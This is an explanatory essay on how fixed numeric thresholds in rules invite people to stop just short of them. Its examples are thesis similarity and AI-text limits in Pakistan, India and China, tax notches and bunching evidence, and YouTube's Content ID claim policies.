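# Numeric thresholds in law and the incentive to stay just below them: similarity scores, tax lines, compute limits and pass marks

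## Why a fixed number in a rule rewards stopping just short of it

Many laws and institutional rules attach a consequence to a fixed number. The *Plagiarism Policy* of Mohammad Ali Jinnah University in Karachi, Pakistan, for example, allows a thesis to be evaluated only if its similarity index, a percentage produced by text-matching software, is below 20% in total and below 5% for any single source. A thesis that meets the single-source limit goes to the examiners at 19% but not at 21%. In a thesis of 50,000 words, that difference is about 1,000 words of matching text. An author who sees a score of 21% and knows the limit will probably rework some pages until the software returns 19%. Reducing the score to 10% would take more work and bring no further benefit under the policy.

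A *threshold trigger* is a provision that starts or stops a legal consequence when a measured quantity crosses a fixed number. Legislators use threshold triggers for company turnover and for the computing power used to build AI models, and education ministries use them for exam marks. Anyone who can adjust the measured quantity gains by stopping on the safe side of the line. They gain just as much if the adjustment does nothing about the problem the rule was meant to address.

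That gap exists because the quantity is nearly always a *proxy*, something officials measure in place of the harm or quality they care about. Universities care about students who pass off other people's work as their own, but the software only finds strings of words that also occur elsewhere. Turnitin, which makes the most widely used program, tells its customers that the percentage is not a plagiarism score and that no single figure is "acceptable". According to National Chengchi University's *Turnitin Instructor Guide*, the software may miss text that a student has translated from another language, and it cannot detect copied diagrams or images. UBC Okanagan (2023) tells its students that a high score can simply mean the work contains many quotations. International Islamic University Islamabad's *Turnitin Policy* requires authors to remove the reference list before they upload a thesis,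 because leaving it in raises the score.

AI regulation has the same difficulty. *Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, is a proxy for how capable and dangerous the model may be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, calls compute thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

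### What a similarity score can be

A *similarity score* is a number from software that expresses how much of one item matches others. In the thesis case it is a share of words. Turnitin compares a text with web pages, periodicals and earlier student papers, and reports the percentage of matching or similar text. Systems for music and video usually work from a fingerprint, a compact summary of a recording's sound or pictures. The operator stores fingerprints of protected works and searches each new upload's fingerprint for matching stretches, so the natural unit is seconds of matching material. A newer method uses a model trained to turn each item into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar items get similar lists. The score then measures how close two lists are, often by the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when both point in the same direction. Scores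 from different methods are not interchangeable. A cosine of 0.8 does not mean that anyone copied 80% of anything, and two embedding models can give quite different values for the same pair of pictures. A limit therefore has a definite meaning only for one system, and often only for one version of it.

### Rules and standards

The University of Leeds' *Use of Turnitin for screening of postgraduate researcher assessed work* sets no similarity percentage above which a case goes to further investigation. Instead, academics decide whether the author has quoted the matching text correctly, and whether it consists of stock phrases of the discipline or of the author's own earlier work. Lawyers call a test like this, stated in words and judged case by case, a *standard*. "Reasonable care" is a standard, as is "substantial similarity", which American courts use in copyright cases. Lawyers usually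 call the opposite a *rule*, and a fixed number is about as pure a rule as a lawmaker can write.

Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, collected many of the old arguments for and against fixed rules, starting from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering. Rules restrain officials from deciding on improper grounds and let people know in advance what officials will do, but they are imprecise. Suppose the law denies immature people the power to make contracts because they lack free will. If lawmakers set the age of majority at 21, they will exclude some 20-year-olds with good judgement and admit some 22-year-olds without it. A lawmaker who picks the number has decided that these errors do less damage than letting an official assess the free will of each person who signs a contract.

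Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create than standards, because someone has to work out their content before anyone acts. Standards cost more to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the court that judges the conduct afterwards. So a number is most attractive where the same question comes up thousands of times a year, as it does with theses and tax returns. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

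That last advantage also causes a problem, because someone who can easily find out how a rule applies can also find out how little they need to change. The age of majority avoids this problem because nobody can hold their own age at 20, so its errors fall on people more or less by accident. Writers have some control over which side of a similarity limit they end up on, so its errors are no longer accidental. Kennedy wrote that the proverbial "bad man", who looks at the law only for what it will do to him, can "walk the line" that a rule draws and commit fraud with impunity. Turnitin's own help page includes the question "How do I keep my score under a certain percentage?" The entry is evidence only that people ask, and some of them may just want to cite properly.

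A standard leaves someone who wants to stop just short of the limit less sure of where it is, and so may keep them further from it. Kennedy lists familiar replies to this. A vague test also frightens people away from conduct that nobody objects to. For example, a student who cannot tell how much quotation is safe quotes less than the subject needs. Severe but uncertain penalties often deter little, and a mild penalty that people expect with near certainty may control them better. A fixed line can also put the people it protects on their guard, as when a young adult who turns 21 knows to read contracts more carefully. And people may assume a number where the authorities have set none. UBC Okanagan has no fixed limit, yet its handout has to correct the belief that any score under 20% is acceptable.

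Evidence that people do walk the line comes from business law. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, drew on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators in Britain and Australia. McBarnet's name for the practice is "creative compliance": keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. One of the examples turns on a number. Under the British Companies Act 1985 a company had to include the debts of its subsidiaries in its accounts, and company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. Firms responded as follows:

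- Company B issued two classes of shares, half of them ordinary shares for A and half preference shares for A's bank. A then owned exactly 50%, which is not more than half.
- A and the bank each appointed half the directors, so A did not control who sat on the board.
- Each director whom A appointed had two votes, and each of the bank's directors had one. A won every vote.

B could now borrow heavily without the debt appearing in A's accounts. McBarnet reports that well-known companies routinely used such devices in the 1980s. Interviews cannot show how many companies did so or how much debt they kept off their accounts, but they establish that professional advisers designed arrangements around the definition. People also exploit uncertain laws, as McBarnet concedes, but rigid definitions and thresholds are easier to exploit.

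Lawmakers can respond in several ways, all with drawbacks. They can write another narrow rule each time, which is expensive and may leave the law lagging behind, or adopt a broad standard, which will catch conduct it should not. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes both problems. Lawmakers can also add an *anti-avoidance rule*, which disregards or punishes arrangements made mainly to stay on the safe side of a line. Or they can keep the number but weaken its effect by making it a *rebuttable presumption*, a conclusion that the law draws from a number unless someone proves otherwise. The Islamabad guidelines come close to this. An author with a similarity score of 19% or less may get the benefit of the doubt, but the thesis still needs revision if one uncited source accounts for 5% or more.

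Institutions can interpret the same numeric limit differently. In April 2025, Shahid's help page for the Aga Khan University library, *What is the maximum similarity index allowed by the HEC?*, gave the limit set by Pakistan's Higher Education Commission as less than 19%. A thesis with exactly 19% similarity fails under that reading but passes at Mohammad Ali Jinnah University, which says it follows the same commission's policy.

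### Notches, kinks and the cost of moving

How strongly a threshold affects people's behavior depends on what changes there. Economists who study taxes distinguish a *notch*, where the total cost or benefit jumps, so one unit more or less matters a great deal, from a *kink*, where only the rate changes. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) describes a notch as a break in the level of a person's options and a kink as a break in their slope.

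In an invented income tax, people who earn up to 10,000 pay 10%. If people above that line pay 20% on their whole income, the line is a notch. Someone earning 10,000 pays 1,000 and keeps 9,000, while someone earning 10,001 pays just over 2,000 and keeps about 8,001. A person has to earn 11,250 before they again keep 9,000. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), a study of income tax records from Pakistan, calls the range in between strictly dominated, because a person in it could have more money and more leisure by moving down to the line. If the 20% rate applies only to the part of income above 10,000, the line is a kink. Each unit of income above the line is then taxed at 0.20 instead of 0.10, which is a reason to work slightly less, but no one is worse off for having crossed. The thesis limit is a notch, because at 20% the author loses access to the examiners altogether.

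The result to look for at a threshold is *bunching*, meaning more cases just on the favourable side than a smooth distribution would contain. The favourable side is below the line for a tax or a similarity limit and above it for a pass mark. The amount of bunching depends on the *adjustment cost*, which is the money, work or risk of discovery involved in moving the measured quantity by a given amount.

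People can move a number in two ways. A *real adjustment* changes the conduct that the makers of the rule care about, as when a student drops a borrowed argument and works out a new one. A *cosmetic adjustment* changes only the number, as when the student keeps the argument and swaps the words. McBarnet describes a clear case of cosmetic adjustment in London's financial sector, where employers changed the form of bonuses but not their substance to avoid national insurance contributions, a payroll charge. They first paid bonuses in shares, which carried no charge. When the government extended the charge to payment in anything traded on a recognised exchange, they switched to fine wine, which employees could also turn into cash at once.

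### A limit of 20 points, worked through

A simple model shows which authors lower their similarity scores and by how much. Suppose a score of 20 or less is safe, and a higher score brings a penalty, such as delay or lost fees, equivalent to 100 units of effort. Each author has a natural score, the score the text would get without a limit. Lowering it by *d* points takes *d*² units of effort, because the first matching phrases are easy to rework and later ones are harder.

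An author with a natural score *s* above 20 does best either to leave the text alone and lose 100, or to cut to exactly 20 and lose (*s* − 20)². Cutting only part of the way takes work and still leaves the loss of 100, while cutting below 20 takes more work and gains nothing. So the author cuts whenever (*s* − 20)² is less than 100, that is, when *s* is below 30. An author at exactly 30 is indifferent. Everyone whose natural score lies between 20 and 30 ends up at 20, which leaves that range empty.

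Now suppose that rewriting software cuts the effort to a quarter, so that lowering the score by *d* points takes *d*²/4 units of effort. The author lowers the score whenever (*s* − 20)² is less than 400, which means up to a natural score of 40.

| Natural score | Cost of cutting to 20 by hand | Final score | Cost of cutting to 20 with software | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 20 |
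| 25 | 25 | 20 | 6.25 | 20 |
| 29 | 81 | 20 | 20.25 | 20 |
| 35 | 225 | 35 | 56.25 | 20 |
| 39 | 361 | 39 | 90.25 | 20 |
| 45 | 625 | 45 | 156.25 | 45 |

The authors whom the software brings under the line are the ones who started furthest above it. A thesis that scores 35 matches other sources in more than a third of its text, and is presumably the sort the university had in mind when it set a limit. Software also changes how authors lower their scores. If real rethinking still takes *d*² in effort and reworded copying takes a quarter of that, authors who care only about the score will choose the rewording, whether they start at 21 or 39.

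Tightening the rule does not help much in this model. If the university raises the penalty for crossing the limit from 100 to 400, authors with natural scores up to 40 cut to 20, just as they do when the work takes a quarter of the effort. If it lowers the limit from 20 to 10 and keeps the penalty at 100, only authors with natural scores up to 20 cut. An author at 25, who used to cut to 20, would now have to remove 15 points, which takes 225 units of effort. That is more than the penalty, so the author no longer cuts, and the stricter limit raises the score from 20 to 25.

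Real authors differ in ways the model leaves out. They vary in skill and scruples, some do not know their score before they submit, and some would never reword a copied passage just to lower a score. The pattern remains despite these differences, but some people stay in the range that the model predicts will be empty, and the cluster below the line is a little more spread out.

### What would count as evidence of gaming

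The model predicts a pile-up at the line and a gap just beyond it, and researchers can look for both. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) traces this method to the economist Emmanuel Saez, who in 2010 used the pile-up at kinks in the tax schedule to estimate how strongly people respond to tax rates. The paper notes that the method is appealing because it needs only anonymous counts of tax returns at each income level. The researcher counts cases in narrow bands, fits a smooth curve through the bands well away from the line, and extends the curve across it. The bunching is the excess of cases over the curve on the favourable side of the line.

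A cluster just below a threshold is, on its own, weak evidence that people are trying to stay under it, because people like round numbers and many thresholds are round numbers. A gap just above the threshold strengthens the case, since a liking for round numbers would not explain it. But a gap can also result from which records are kept. If a university accepts only theses with similarity scores of 20% or less and archives only those it accepts, the archive will contain no scores above 20% even if no author changed a word.

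Comparing the data before and after a line moves gives stronger evidence, because if the pile moves too, habit and round numbers become poor explanations. Kleven and Waseem could make this comparison because in 2008 Pakistan allowed wage earners to choose a new tax schedule that in effect replaced the old notches with kinks. The pile-ups and gaps at the old notches disappeared. For theses, the most direct version would compare each author's first upload with the final one, if the university keeps both.

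A cluster of cases just below a threshold doesn't show whether the adjustment was real or cosmetic. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a second measure that is harder to fake. Using Pakistani tax records, Kleven and Waseem compared the income people declared with the wages their employers reported to the tax authority. A university could ask examiners to read samples of theses from just below the similarity limit and from well below it, without showing them the scores.

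Even good evidence of this kind is about groups. Suppose the smooth curve predicts 200 theses at 18% or 19% and the university finds 300. About 100 authors have probably moved there. Accusing the author of a random one of the 300 of gaming will be wrong about two times in three, and some of the authors who did move will have done so by writing more of their own text. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, so proof about a single thesis has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier drafts or the passages themselves.

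## Similarity limits for theses in India and AI-text limits in China

In July 2018, India's University Grants Commission, which sets standards for higher education, put similarity percentages into national regulations. *Promotion of Academic Integrity and Prevention of Plagiarism in Higher Educational Institutions* (2018) covers students, teachers, researchers and other staff at every university and college in the country. It sorts plagiarism into four levels by the percentage of text that matches other sources. The Pakistani policy described above mainly uses one threshold, at 20%, but the Indian regulations have three, and a heavier penalty starts at each.

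| Similarity | Penalty for a thesis | Penalty for a published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | None | None |
| Above 10%, up to 40% | Student submits a revised thesis within a set period of at most six months | Author withdraws the manuscript |
| Above 40%, up to 60% | Student may not submit a revised thesis for one year | Author also loses one annual pay increment and may not supervise new research students for two years |
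| Above 60% | University cancels the student's registration | Author also loses two increments and may not supervise new research students for three years |

The penalty jumps at each of the three lines. A student at 40% can hand in a revised thesis within months, while a student at 41% has to wait a year. A repeat offence moves the offender up one level.

Under the regulations, the similarity percentage excludes attributed quotations, the bibliography, the table of contents, the preface, the acknowledgements, generic terms, laws, standard symbols and standard equations. The remaining text, from the abstract to the recommendations, should contain no similarities except common knowledge and coincidental phrases of up to 14 consecutive words.

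A similarity score alone isn't enough to find someone guilty of plagiarism. A complaint first goes to a departmental panel made up of the head of department, a senior academic from outside the department and someone who knows the matching software. That panel has 45 days to assess the level of plagiarism and recommend a penalty. An institutional panel of four, including one member from outside the institution, then has another 45 days to review the recommendation. The university may impose a penalty only after it has established misconduct "without doubt" and the accused has used up every appeal.

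Most students probably deal with the similarity score long before a panel does. The regulations require universities to give students access to the software, and each student signs a statement that the thesis has been checked with an approved tool. The University of Delhi's *Similarity Detection and Plagiarism Verification of M.Phil. Dissertation/Ph.D. Thesis* asks for the thesis or dissertation at least ten days before the submission deadline. Supervisors also have a stake in the result because they certify that the work is free of plagiarism. According to NDTV's *UGC Introduces Tougher Curbs On AI Misuse And Plagiarism In PhD Research*, the commission may now stop them from taking new doctoral candidates if substantial or repeated plagiarism is found.

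Pandita and Singh (2019), in *Regulations to Prevent Plagiarism in Higher Education in India*, observe that authors who scan a manuscript before submission can reduce its similarity score to zero, so the panels have no case to hear. They would like the panels to assess every similarity report instead of waiting for someone to allege plagiarism.

### From four levels to a 10% cap

The University of Hyderabad's *Promotion of Academic Integrity and Prevention of Plagiarism in Higher Educational Institutions* applied the national regulations to MPhil and PhD theses submitted from 1 January 2019. It added that, "as a consequence", the university would permit a similarity index of only 10%. Under the national regulations, a student at 15% gets an investigation, a chance to reply and time to revise. The Hyderabad circular makes 10% a condition of submission, so the university no longer needs to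 ask whether the matching words are plagiarism.

Whether a thesis meets a plain cap depends heavily on what the software counts. Suppose it marks 9,000 words of a 60,000-word thesis as matching, which gives 15%. The regulations exclude bibliographies and attributed quotations, so if those account for 4,000 and 1,500 of the matching words, 3,500 remain, or about 6%. The thesis then passes a 10% cap only if someone has applied the exclusions. Pandita and Singh argue that only a supervisor or subject expert can do this reliably, because the software can't judge whether an author has acknowledged a source properly. The regulations also let each institution choose its software, and different programs search different databases.

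Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore also checks every thesis with matching software but, like Turnitin, recognises no universally acceptable score. NTU's *Guide on the Use of Similarity Checkers* compares a student whose 22% score comes entirely from the bibliography, and who has done nothing wrong, with one whose 7% score comes entirely from direct copying, which is plagiarism. Under the Indian regulations, a score of 7% falls in the level that carries no penalty.

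Pandita and Singh also object on principle. They think the commission has permitted theft up to a certain amount, and they would allow the 10% margin only to students and new scholars. Jabir (2026), in *Plagiarism Consequences in Indian Academic Research*, sees an advantage in the 2018 regulations because they measure how much text an author copied. India's Copyright Act reserves its criminal penalties for deliberate copying, which can be hard to prove. Measuring the amount copied makes it harder for plagiarists to escape by pleading ignorance, but it also catches authors who forgot a citation.

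### What Indian scores looked like around 2018

The 10% line was well below what Indian theses had been scoring. Kumar (2019), in *Similarity Index of Doctoral Theses Submitted to Universities in Kerala*, took a random sample of 70 theses from 2010 to 2017 and ran them through Urkund, the program a national agency supplied to universities. The average score was 19.9%. Science theses averaged 16%, English 26% and arts subjects, which included economics and education, 26.6%. Kumar gives 33 averages by subject and university, and the only one below 10% comes from a single botany thesis.

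These scores may overstate the copying, since later authors may have borrowed from the theses. Kumar had to leave out theses in languages other than English because the software didn't give reliable results for them. A cap could hardly have constrained their authors at the time.

Scores were higher still at Osmania University, also in Hyderabad, which began checking doctoral theses with Turnitin in July 2018. Hyd Khabar's *New ‘Plagiarism Check’ In Research Content At Osmania University* (2018) reported that the typical thesis scored 30 to 40% and a few came close to 60%. Candidates submitted 126 theses from April to June (42 a month) but only 91 from July to October (about 23 a month). Some may have hurried to submit before the checks began, which would exaggerate the drop, and others may have held their theses back to rework them.

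Nobody appears to have published the distribution of scores for Indian theses submitted after 2018. The incentives give reason to expect bunching just below 10%, 40% or 60%, but no one has measured it. Averages like Kumar's couldn't show whether scores bunch, even if they covered later years, because an average of 9% could come from theses spread evenly between 0 and 18% or from theses packed just under 10%.

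### China's second percentage

Matching software can miss text that is not the author's own work, and generative AI has made this problem much worse. As NTU's guide notes, AI-generated text may match nothing in the database. Chinese universities, which introduced text matching more than 20 years ago, have responded by adding a second percentage, the share of a thesis that detection software classes as probably machine-written. Students call it the "AI rate". In 2024 at least 15 universities announced that they would check it, according to Sixth Tone's *For Chinese Students, the New Tactic Against AI Checks*. Those that published a limit set it between 20 and 40%.

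Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics (2025), in *关于进一步加强研究生学位论文学术不端行为检测工作的通知*, allows an AI-text score of up to 15% for doctoral theses, because a doctorate should show that the author can do creative research independently. The limit is 20% for full-time master's students, and part-time master's students may have up to 25% in view of their circumstances. Whatever the score, the university forbids students to generate core ideas, main data, analysis, experimental design or conclusions directly with AI.

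Limits elsewhere differ widely, as China Newsweek (2026), in *毕业生忙着证明论文是人写的*, and Lin (2026), in *畢業論文AI偵測超標會擋答辯？*, found when they compared universities' rules.

| University | Limit on AI-flagged text | What happens above it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan University | 20% in the humanities, 15% in science, engineering and medicine | In one engineering department, no thesis defence | China Newsweek |
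| Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics | 15, 20 or 25% by degree | Revision and a second test before outside review | Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics |
| Jimei University, finance college | Below 30% | Revision; tests before the defence and again before filing | Lin |
| Zhejiang University of Science and Technology | Below 40% | No defence until the student passes a retest or wins an objection | Lin |
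| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics; Guangxi Normal University; Hebei University of Engineering | 40% | Not stated | China Newsweek |

University officials say the caps are meant to permit some AI use while keeping the main work with the student. Kong Lintao of Tianjin University of Science and Technology, where the limit is 40%, gave that reason in Asia News Network's *Artificial intelligence usage on student theses debated in Chinese universities* (2025). China Newsweek relays press reports that an official at the aeronautics university in Nanjing said something similar and added that the number was not the university's only basis for judgement. Zhang Linghan, an AI law specialist at China University of Political Science and Law, explained in Xinhua's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses* (2026) that caps are easy to administer and can deter students.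 Experts quoted in Huxiu's *这届毕业生，忙着让论文与AI划清界限* (2026) described detection as a second-best solution for universities with too few supervisors for their students.

East China Normal University, one of the first to issue guidelines, originally set a limit of 20%. Wang Feng, a dean there, told Xinhua that the limit covered only text that students took directly from an AI system and left unchanged. Students know roughly how much of this text a thesis contains, but a detector cannot measure it, and its score is a poor proxy.

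### What the detectors get wrong

A student can respond to a similarity report because it shows the source of each match, but an AI-detection report has no sources to check. According to Zhang, commercial detectors rely on statistical features such as *perplexity*, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and *burstiness*, the variation in its rhythm. They are based on the assumption that machine prose is smoother and more uniform than human prose, but good academic prose is often smooth and uniform too.

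Reporters have found that AI detectors both miss AI-written text and flag human writing. In *高校严查论文AI率，帮学生“降写”成火爆生意*, National Business Daily (2026) ran one text through three services and got 90.2%, 95.77% and 69.2%. In *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives*, Hu and Zhang (2026) submitted an article written entirely by the AI model DeepSeek, and one commercial service scored it at 0%. A Sichuan University student who admitted to China Newsweek that AI had written most of the thesis got 2% from one detector and 60% from another. Asia News Network reported that Zhu Ziqing's classic twentieth-century essay *Moonlight over the Lotus Pond* scored 62.88%.

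A handful of texts is too few to estimate an error rate. But the 58-point gap on the Sichuan thesis is more than twice the difference between the strictest and most lenient university limits, so the choice of detector can matter more than the choice of limit.

### The rewriting trade

Caps on the AI rate created a market for services that lower it. In 2024 Sixth Tone found sellers who asked about 150 yuan to lower a 10,000-character text's AI rate from 40% to below 10%, and 180 yuan to get it below 5%. By June 2026 National Business Daily had found an automated service that charged 3 yuan per thousand characters, or 5 yuan to lower both the AI rate and the similarity score. The seller had made 4,166 sales. Rewriting by hand cost 20 to 35 yuan per thousand characters, according to Huxiu's *为降论文AI率，毕业生开始故意写病句* (2026). At these rates, lowering the AI rate of a 20,000-character thesis would cost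 60 yuan with software or 400 to 700 yuan by hand.

Several sellers asked China Newsweek's reporter for the current score, the target score and the name of the detector before quoting a price, which shows that students are buying a lower score. Some charged extra to bring a thesis below 15%. Wanfang and VIP, two academic database companies whose detectors universities use, sell score reduction as well as detection, as does the checking service PaperPass. Their prices range from 5 to 10 yuan per thousand characters.

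These services often produce bad writing. When National Business Daily's reporter bought the 3-yuan service, the score of a test article fell from 95.77% to 11.3%, but the prose became too awkward and colloquial for an academic paper. A student in Guangdong paid 360 yuan to lower her score from 14% to 7% and told Sixth Tone that the result "did not resemble human language at all". Her university hadn't yet introduced a detector. Rest of World described a thesis in which a rewriting service had changed "semiconductor" to "0.5 conductor".

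Some buyers don't get the lower score they paid for. *Experts wary of AI-driven content tool* (Li, 2025) describes a woman who paid 3,000 yuan to lower her thesis's score from 70% to the required 20%. The university's own tool still showed 60%, she couldn't reach the seller, and she had to revise the thesis herself. Huxiu reports that one thesis's score rose from 99% to 99.6% after an acquaintance reworked it by hand.

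Liu Tianyuan, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told National Business Daily that the sellers' systems are very probably ordinary language models with instructions for avoiding detection. A job might cost the seller less than one yuan. In the previous section's model, the adjustment cost has collapsed only for cosmetic adjustment, since writing the thesis oneself takes as long as before.

### Students who wrote their own theses

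Liu also said that ghostwriters' customers have changed. They used to be a minority of students who didn't want to write a thesis, but now they include students who wrote their own and whose work detectors wrongly flagged. A student who has copied text can respond to a high similarity score by replacing it with original work, but a student whose own sentences were flagged has no AI text to remove and can only make cosmetic changes.

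Interviews from three graduation seasons contain many such cases. A student at Huazhong University of Science and Technology told the *Economic Observer*, in an article republished by Huxiu, that a thesis typed out word by word had scored 36%, against a limit of 20%, while at least five or six classmates had used AI to write theirs and scored close to zero. Hu and Zhang interviewed a postgraduate who spent 780 yuan, about 110 dollars, on repeated revision and retesting after descriptions of the student's own experiments were flagged. A German-literature student told Rest of World that a detector had flagged her paper as half machine-written, though she had used AI only to polish a few paragraphs. She felt punished "for writing too well".

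These accounts are hard to check. Most of the students are anonymous, they have a reason to play down their use of AI, and reporters look for people with a grievance. Still, the DeepSeek article and the classic essay, whose origins nobody disputes, make the students' complaint plausible. Most of the students Hu and Zhang interviewed did not oppose detection as such, and they acknowledged that some classmates rely on AI too much.

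The cap can also prevent improvements to a thesis. A law graduate in Zhejiang told Hu and Zhang that supervisors rarely suggest substantive changes to a final draft, because even small edits might push it over the limit. Deng Yile, a lawyer whom National Business Daily consulted, considers paid score reduction a special form of ghostwriting and therefore academic misconduct. On that view, an honest student who panics and pays for it commits the kind of misconduct the cap is meant to deter.

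### Whether scores gather below the Chinese limits

No one seems to have measured bunching in China either. *2026年上半年研究生学位论文评查情况通报* (Lanzhou University of Finance and Economics, 2026) has the best official figures, which cover the first half-year under the university's new limits. Of 1,048 postgraduates, 23 exceeded the AI limit at the first official test and 28 exceeded the limit on copied text. All of them passed after revision. The university published no individual scores, so it isn't possible to tell how close the other theses were to the limits.

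At most 23 students, or 2.2%, can have failed the first official AI test by mistake. But students could pay for private tests before the official one, and nobody knows how many had already rewritten their work. The university also sent the theses to outside reviewers, and the share of reviews that rated a thesis good or excellent was 5.48 percentage points higher than a year earlier. Prose quality doesn't seem to have collapsed overall, but results from one year at one university aren't enough to isolate the effect of the caps.

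When journalists report both the limit and the scores, students often finish far below the limit. A journalism student with a 20% limit lowered their score from 24% to 3.8%, according to Asia News Network. The German-literature student had a limit of 30% and ended at 2%. Lin reports that a student at Zhejiang University of Science and Technology, who said he had written the thesis himself, spent several days rewriting it and lowered his score from 60% to under 10%, though he only needed to get below 40%.

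The simple model predicted that people would stop exactly at the line, because going further takes effort and brings no benefit. That holds when authors know what score the university will see. Chinese students often don't, because detectors disagree and, as Wang told Xinhua, the same service can score the same paper differently on different days, so they have good reason to leave a margin. TMTPost's *这届毕业生，卡在 AI 率里* describes two other risks. One student met the limit but had to defend the thesis a second time because the score was high for the class. Another got a call a year after graduating because a spot check had put her thesis at 47%, a result that might affect her degree.

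A researcher who counted only the theses within two or three points below a Chinese limit could therefore miss most of the adjustment. Comparing scores from before and after a university introduced its limit would reveal more, especially if the comparison included students' private tests, which the detection companies presumably have on record.

### Universities that loosened their rules

Several universities have kept AI detectors but limited how they use the results. Beijing Normal University (2026) requires an AI check for every bachelor's thesis, but treats the result as a reference and not as a basis for judging originality. Its notice also keeps a limit of 15%, in principle, on copied text, and a student who fails the copying check twice has to write the thesis again. Nanjing University also uses AI scores only as a reference. Southwest University gives them to supervisors to help them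 make decisions, and China University of Petroleum (East China) asks supervisors and examiners to check theses with high scores more closely.

Lin reports that at Shandong University of Finance and Economics, students graduating in 2027 who score 40% or more on the AI test must revise their theses but don't have to upload them for another AI test. They therefore have no AI score to get below after the first test. The university does check copied text a second time, and a student who is still above 30% then fails. Zhejiang University of Science and Technology kept its 40% line but lets students object to a result, and an official there said in June 2026 that no student had graduated late because of the AI check.

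In May 2026 the Chinese Society of Academic Degrees and Graduate Education published guidelines that put more weight on declarations of AI use, records of the writing process and questions at the defence than on detection. But the finance college at Jimei University will test its 2027 graduates twice against its 30% limit, the second time after the defence.

Washington State University in the United States went further than any of these by ending its contract for Turnitin's AI detector, as Davis (2026) told instructors in February in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*. The university kept the text-matching software, which at least shows an instructor the passage a student may have copied.

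## Automatic copyright matching on YouTube and Germany's 15-second rule

YouTube's matching system, Content ID, acts on matches automatically, whereas people at a university decide what to do about a text-matching score. Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings that copyright owners have supplied and applies the consequence each owner chose in advance, which can depend on the length of the match. Since 2021 a German statute has also set length limits, and clips within them get some protection from automatic blocking.

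### How a match becomes a claim

YouTube describes the matching in its transparency report for the second half of 2023, and YouTube's *Upload and match policies*, a help page for copyright owners, explains what happens afterwards. The steps are:

1. A copyright owner delivers a *reference file*, for example a song or a television episode.
2. Content ID fingerprints the file and scans uploaded videos for matching stretches.
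3. When it finds one, it places a *claim* on the video, which links the video to the owner.
4. The owner's *match policy* determines whether YouTube blocks the video, runs advertisements on it, or leaves it up and gives the owner viewing statistics.

Owners can limit a policy to viewers in certain countries or to matches in the sound alone. They can also set a threshold for the amount of matching material, as a length or a percentage, and choose whether to measure it against the upload or the reference file. If a ten-minute holiday video contains 30 seconds of a three-minute song, 5% of the video matches, but the video uses about 17% of the song. A rule that blocks matches above 10% would therefore block the video only if the owner chose to measure against the song.

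YouTube's *Create a policy* gives the example of an owner who is happy for fans to post clips. The owner runs advertisements on videos with less than five minutes of matching material and blocks those with more. This is a notch, because a fan with a clip of five minutes and ten seconds can keep the video online by cutting a little over ten seconds. Owners can also have people review weaker matches. *Route claims for manual review* gives the example of videos that match the owner's work by less than 50%.

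YouTube has added a one-minute threshold for Shorts, its format for brief vertical videos. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, it blocks any Short over that length that has an active claim, even if the copyright owner would have accepted advertisements. The uploader can avoid the block by shortening the video to under a minute, without using any less of the song.

Uploaders learn of a likely claim during the upload, before anyone else has seen the video. They can then cut the matching segment, mute or replace the music, leave the claim in place or dispute it.

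### Claims and disputes in 2025

YouTube's Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to YouTube's latest transparency report, summarised in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. The 4,454 copyright owners who used the system, out of 7,626 with access, accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. They chose to run advertisements on the matched videos for more than 90% of their claims. By the end of 2024, YouTube had paid owners over $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID.

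Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. That makes about 8.7 million successful disputes.

Neither percentage measures how often claims are wrong. Some uploaders with a good case presumably don't dispute a claim, because a dispute without a valid reason can lead to a formal removal request, which can put a copyright strike on the account. Uploaders also win when the owner doesn't respond within 30 days, which doesn't prove that the claim was wrong.

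If the owner rejects the dispute, the uploader can appeal. The owner then has seven days to release the claim or file a removal request. Uploaders won 75% of their appeals in 2025, but in the second half of 2023 they appealed only 6% of the disputes they had lost. An uploader can also contest a removal, and the owner then has to go to court to keep the video down. Uploaders contested removals on 10,698 claims in 2025, and fewer than 1% of those claims led to a lawsuit.

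Some wrong claims come from a bad reference file, and one such file can affect thousands of videos. YouTube describes a case in which a news channel uploaded public-domain footage of a NASA Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the same footage, including NASA's.

### How much music on the platforms is altered

Content ID misses some matches because the uploader used very little of a work or tried to evade detection. YouTube reports that some channels alter the sound or picture of their uploads. Its engineers can make the matching more tolerant, but only up to a point, because looser matching will also produce claims on works that are merely similar.

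The best available measurements of altered music come from Pex, which sells music-identification software. In *The state of modified audio*, Mills (2023) reported on songs that Pex had tracked across more than 20 platforms between July 2021 and March 2023. About 21% of the matches had a changed speed or pitch. The share was nearly 31% on TikTok, 19.81% on Instagram, 18.52% on YouTube and 18.17% on Facebook. In a follow-up with the same title, Mills (2024) put the overall share for 2023 at about 19%. TikTok's share rose from 24.55% in 2022 to 38.03% in 2023.

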